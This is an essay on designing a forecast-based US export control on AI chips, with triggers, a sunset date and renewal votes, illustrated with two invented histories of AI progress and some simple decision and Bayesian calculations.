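Suppose Congress passes a chip control that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law states a forecast that some AI system will pass a named test by the end of 2030, and that Chinese factories will not make enough AI chips to close the gap with the United States until the start of 2034. The test might be whether AI could replace a leading AI company's research staff for no more than five times what the staff costs.

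The *pace* is the yearly rate of progress on a fixed set of measurements, divided by the rate needed to pass the test on schedule. A pace of 1 from the start of 2027 would mean passing the test at the end of 2030. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Assumption | Sign that it is failing | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The AI arrives by the end of 2030 | Pace of 0.5 or less in two yearly reports in a row | The control winds down |
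| It does not arrive much sooner | Pace of 1.5 or more in one report | BIS refuses all licenses for leading chips |
| China cannot make enough chips before 2034 | Chinese output above half of American purchases, in total TPP, in two reports in a row | The control winds down |
| Exported chips stay where the seller says | Inspectors cannot find more than 5 percent of a random sample | Stricter checks within 90 days, same chip limit |

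For the last row, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where chips are, who uses them and for what. All of these checks could be ready in about a year.

The rest of the law would contain the following:

- **Assessor.** A body outside BIS, with access to secret and company data, reports every June 30 from 2028. It publishes its estimate and margin of error, and any change to the measurements applies only to later reports.
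- **Limits on tightening.** A stricter level lapses after a year unless the next report confirms the fast pace or an AI system has passed the test. BIS can also tighten the control in an emergency without waiting for a report, with the same time limit.
- **Expiry date.** The control ends on December 31, 2029, and Congress can renew it for up to three years at a time.
- **Renewal vote.** Each house holds a recorded vote without amendments, and a simple majority is enough. The president must sign the renewal, which has to state a new forecast with a date.
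- **Wind-down.** After the expiry date or a trigger, the control stays in force for six months, and no official can extend this period. Congress can still renew the control during it.
- **No substitute.** For two years after the control ends, the government may not impose the same limits under IEEPA or its ordinary export powers. It can still restrict particular buyers.

A higher voting threshold for renewal would let a minority end a useful control, or demand something unrelated in return for keeping it, as Hungary did with EU sanctions.

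Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, recommends regular threshold updates and a standing technical panel that consults industry. Chipmakers know more than officials about future products, so the assessor should consult them. But they profit from looser limits, which is a reason not to let them write the report.

The law combines a date with triggers because either can fail on its own. Aviation has a similar rule for the software tools that engineers use to certify aircraft. If the conditions of use change, a tool loses its approval unless the user shows that the new conditions are equivalent. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, proposes that documents governing AI systems likewise list the events that end their validity, a time limit that applies even if none of those events occurs, and the person who must start the reassessment.

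### Two invented histories

In both histories the pace is 1 during 2027, which leaves three years' worth of progress to go. Chinese factories catch up at the start of 2034.

In the fast history, the pace rises to 1.75 in January 2028. The remaining progress takes 3 ÷ 1.75 ≈ 1.7 years, so an AI system passes the test in September 2029. The American lead then matters until China catches up, and the control is needed in all six years from 2027 to 2032.

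In the slow history, the pace falls to 0.25 in January 2028. The remaining progress takes 3 ÷ 0.25 = 12 years, so no system passes the test until the end of 2039, long after Chinese factories have caught up. The control has had no reason since January 2028, although nobody could have known this at the time. (At a pace of exactly 0.5, the AI would arrive just as China caught up, which is why the design uses that figure as its lower limit.)

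A permanent control simply continues, and a plain five-year sunset ends at the close of 2031 unless Congress renews it. Under the design, the slow history runs as follows:

1. The report of June 2028 covers six months at the old pace and six at the new one. The average is 0.625, so nothing happens.
2. The report of June 2029 gives 0.25, the first low reading.
3. If Congress does not renew the control at the end of 2029, it ends on June 30, 2030, after the wind-down.
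4. If Congress renews it anyway, the report of June 2030 gives a second low reading, and the control ends on December 31, 2030.

| Control | How Congress votes | Slow history: years without a reason | Fast history: years missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | No vote | 5 | 0 |
| Five-year sunset | Follows the evidence | 4 | 0 |
| Five-year sunset | Always renews | 5 | 0 |
| Five-year sunset | Never renews | 4 | 1 |
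| The design | Follows the evidence | 2.5 | 0 |
| The design | Always renews | 3 | 0 |
| The design | Never renews | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The trigger is most useful when Congress renews out of habit, because it saves two years compared with a permanent control. The danger, shown in the last row, is that if Congress wrongly lets the control lapse in the fast history, the country goes without it for two and a half years under this design, rather than the one year under the plain sunset.

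To compare the design with a permanent control, suppose that a year without a needed control is *k* times as bad as a year with an unneeded one, and that the two histories are equally likely. Suppose also that Congress votes correctly in the slow history but wrongly lets the control lapse with probability *p* in the fast one. The harm across both histories then adds up to 5 for the permanent control and 2.5 + 2.5*pk* for the design, so the design is better if *p* is below 1/*k*.

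If a missing year is ten times worse, Congress must make this mistake less than 10 percent of the time. For someone who gives the fast history a probability of 80 percent, the limit falls to 2.5 percent, and that person could reasonably prefer a permanent control.

The comparison also favors the design because both histories stay far from its triggers. If the true pace were 0.45, a small measurement error could determine whether the control ended.

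### How far to trust the indicators

Suppose an indicator of fast progress appears in 80 percent of fast worlds and 20 percent of slow ones. If officials think the two equally likely and then see the indicator, their belief in a fast world should rise to

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80 percent.

Suppose companies learn to produce the indicator, for example by training models for the tests behind it, so that it also appears in 60 percent of slow worlds. The same calculation then gives 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.3), or only 57 percent. Officials would need five independent readings of the gamed indicator to learn as much as they did from one reading of the original. Speakers at the IRGC conference suggested that governments hire *red teams*, people who look for ways to game a rule before it takes effect. The assessor could have red teams test each indicator in the same way.

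People who start with very different probability estimates will still disagree after seeing a good indicator. Someone who began at 90 percent should move to 97 percent, and someone who began at 10 percent should move to 31 percent. So a trigger has to fix the response in advance, because the evidence won't bring everyone to the same view in time.

Requiring two low readings before the control ends has a similar trade-off. If a report wrongly shows slow progress in 20 percent of fast worlds, requiring two in a row cuts the chance of wrongly ending the control in a fast world from 20 to 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), provided that the reports' errors are independent. But it also cuts the chance of ending the control on time in a slow world from 80 to 64 percent. If a flaw in the same test causes both errors, the second report adds much less protection.

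Legislators may ignore the evidence. Suppose each yearly renewal has a 95 percent chance of passing, whatever the assessor reports. The control then lasts 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 years on average and has a 60 percent chance of surviving ten votes. With three-year terms and the same chance of renewal, it lasts 60 years on average. The design therefore includes a trigger that ends the control without a vote, although Congress could always pass a law to remove the trigger.

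### Rivals, companies and allies

A chip control that rests on a forecast can still work if a rival waits for it to expire, because the control is meant to delay the rival until the AI arrives, and a rival that waits is being delayed. Waiting would be a serious problem for sanctions meant to change a government's behavior, like the Cuba embargo. A rival facing a chip control also can't be sure that the expiry date will hold, because Congress may renew the control if progress is fast.

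An expiry date might even slow the Chinese chip industry, because investors in a new factory would have to consider whether American chips will be back on the market before the factory starts production. But this effect is probably small, because China's leaders have seen enough sudden changes in American policy to want their own supply anyway.

Companies have a stronger objection because they must plan investments that outlast a three-year control. McCray and colleagues speculate that regulated firms may prefer a poor rule that stays the same to one that keeps changing. At the IRGC conference, Kenneth Oye added that firms expect changing rules to only get stricter. A trigger for loosening addresses that fear, provided it has led to looser rules at least once.

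The present system gives companies neither notice of the next change nor a stated condition for it. Under the design, a chipmaker could follow the same measurements as the government and would get six months' notice before the control ended. It would get no such notice before the control tightened, to prevent stockpiling.

Allies have a stronger case than companies. Casey (2023) explains in *Export Controls—International Coordination* that Congress wants allies to adopt similar controls so that buyers can't get the same goods elsewhere and American exporters aren't at a disadvantage. An ally that has to pass its own law, and perhaps give up sales, may not bother for a control that could end in three years. The United States could align the expiry dates and let allies help choose the assessor, but some would probably still refuse. A government that depends heavily on allied cooperation might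 therefore choose a five-year term and rely more on the triggers.

### Brinkmanship and late evidence

A deadline gives bargaining power to anyone who can block a renewal, as the disputes over Section 702 showed. McCray and colleagues raise the more general worry that new evidence may reopen old debates and undo a compromise.

A guaranteed vote without amendments would remove some of the opportunities for this. The six-month wind-down, like Section 702's transition clause, would prevent a sudden gap but reduce the pressure to vote on time. Neither rule is secure, since each house can change its own procedures and the president can still threaten a veto. If a control is nearly certain to be needed for many years, a deadline may not be worth the risk of a wrongful lapse. A deadline makes much more sense when the control depends on an uncertain forecast, because Congress should reopen the old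 compromise if the forecast fails.

The most serious objection is that good evidence may arrive too late. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, discusses what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". A government may entrench a bad measure if it acts early, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm.

In the fast history, the pace is 1.375 in the June 2028 report, too low to tighten the control. It is 1.75 in the June 2029 report, and BIS tightens the control that July, about 11 weeks before an AI system passes the test. A ban on chip sales takes at least a year to affect new models, so this one would come far too late.

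Xavier recommends reviews every three or six months. With a report at the end of 2028, the control would have tightened about eight and a half months before the AI arrived, which is still too late. If the assessor had measured the pace over six months instead of twelve, the control could have tightened in July 2028, more than 14 months before the AI arrived. But a six-month measurement would react to a single unusual model or a temporary burst of results, causing more false alarms.

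In the fast history, therefore, only the control already in force at the start of 2027 matters. If a government believes that very powerful AI could arrive within three years, it should set the initial limit strictly enough for that case and use the triggers mainly to loosen it. A strict limit costs more in the slow history, where American companies lose sales for at least two and a half years to guard against an early arrival that does not happen. The expiry date and the loosening trigger both reduce that cost, which makes a strict initial limit easier to justify.
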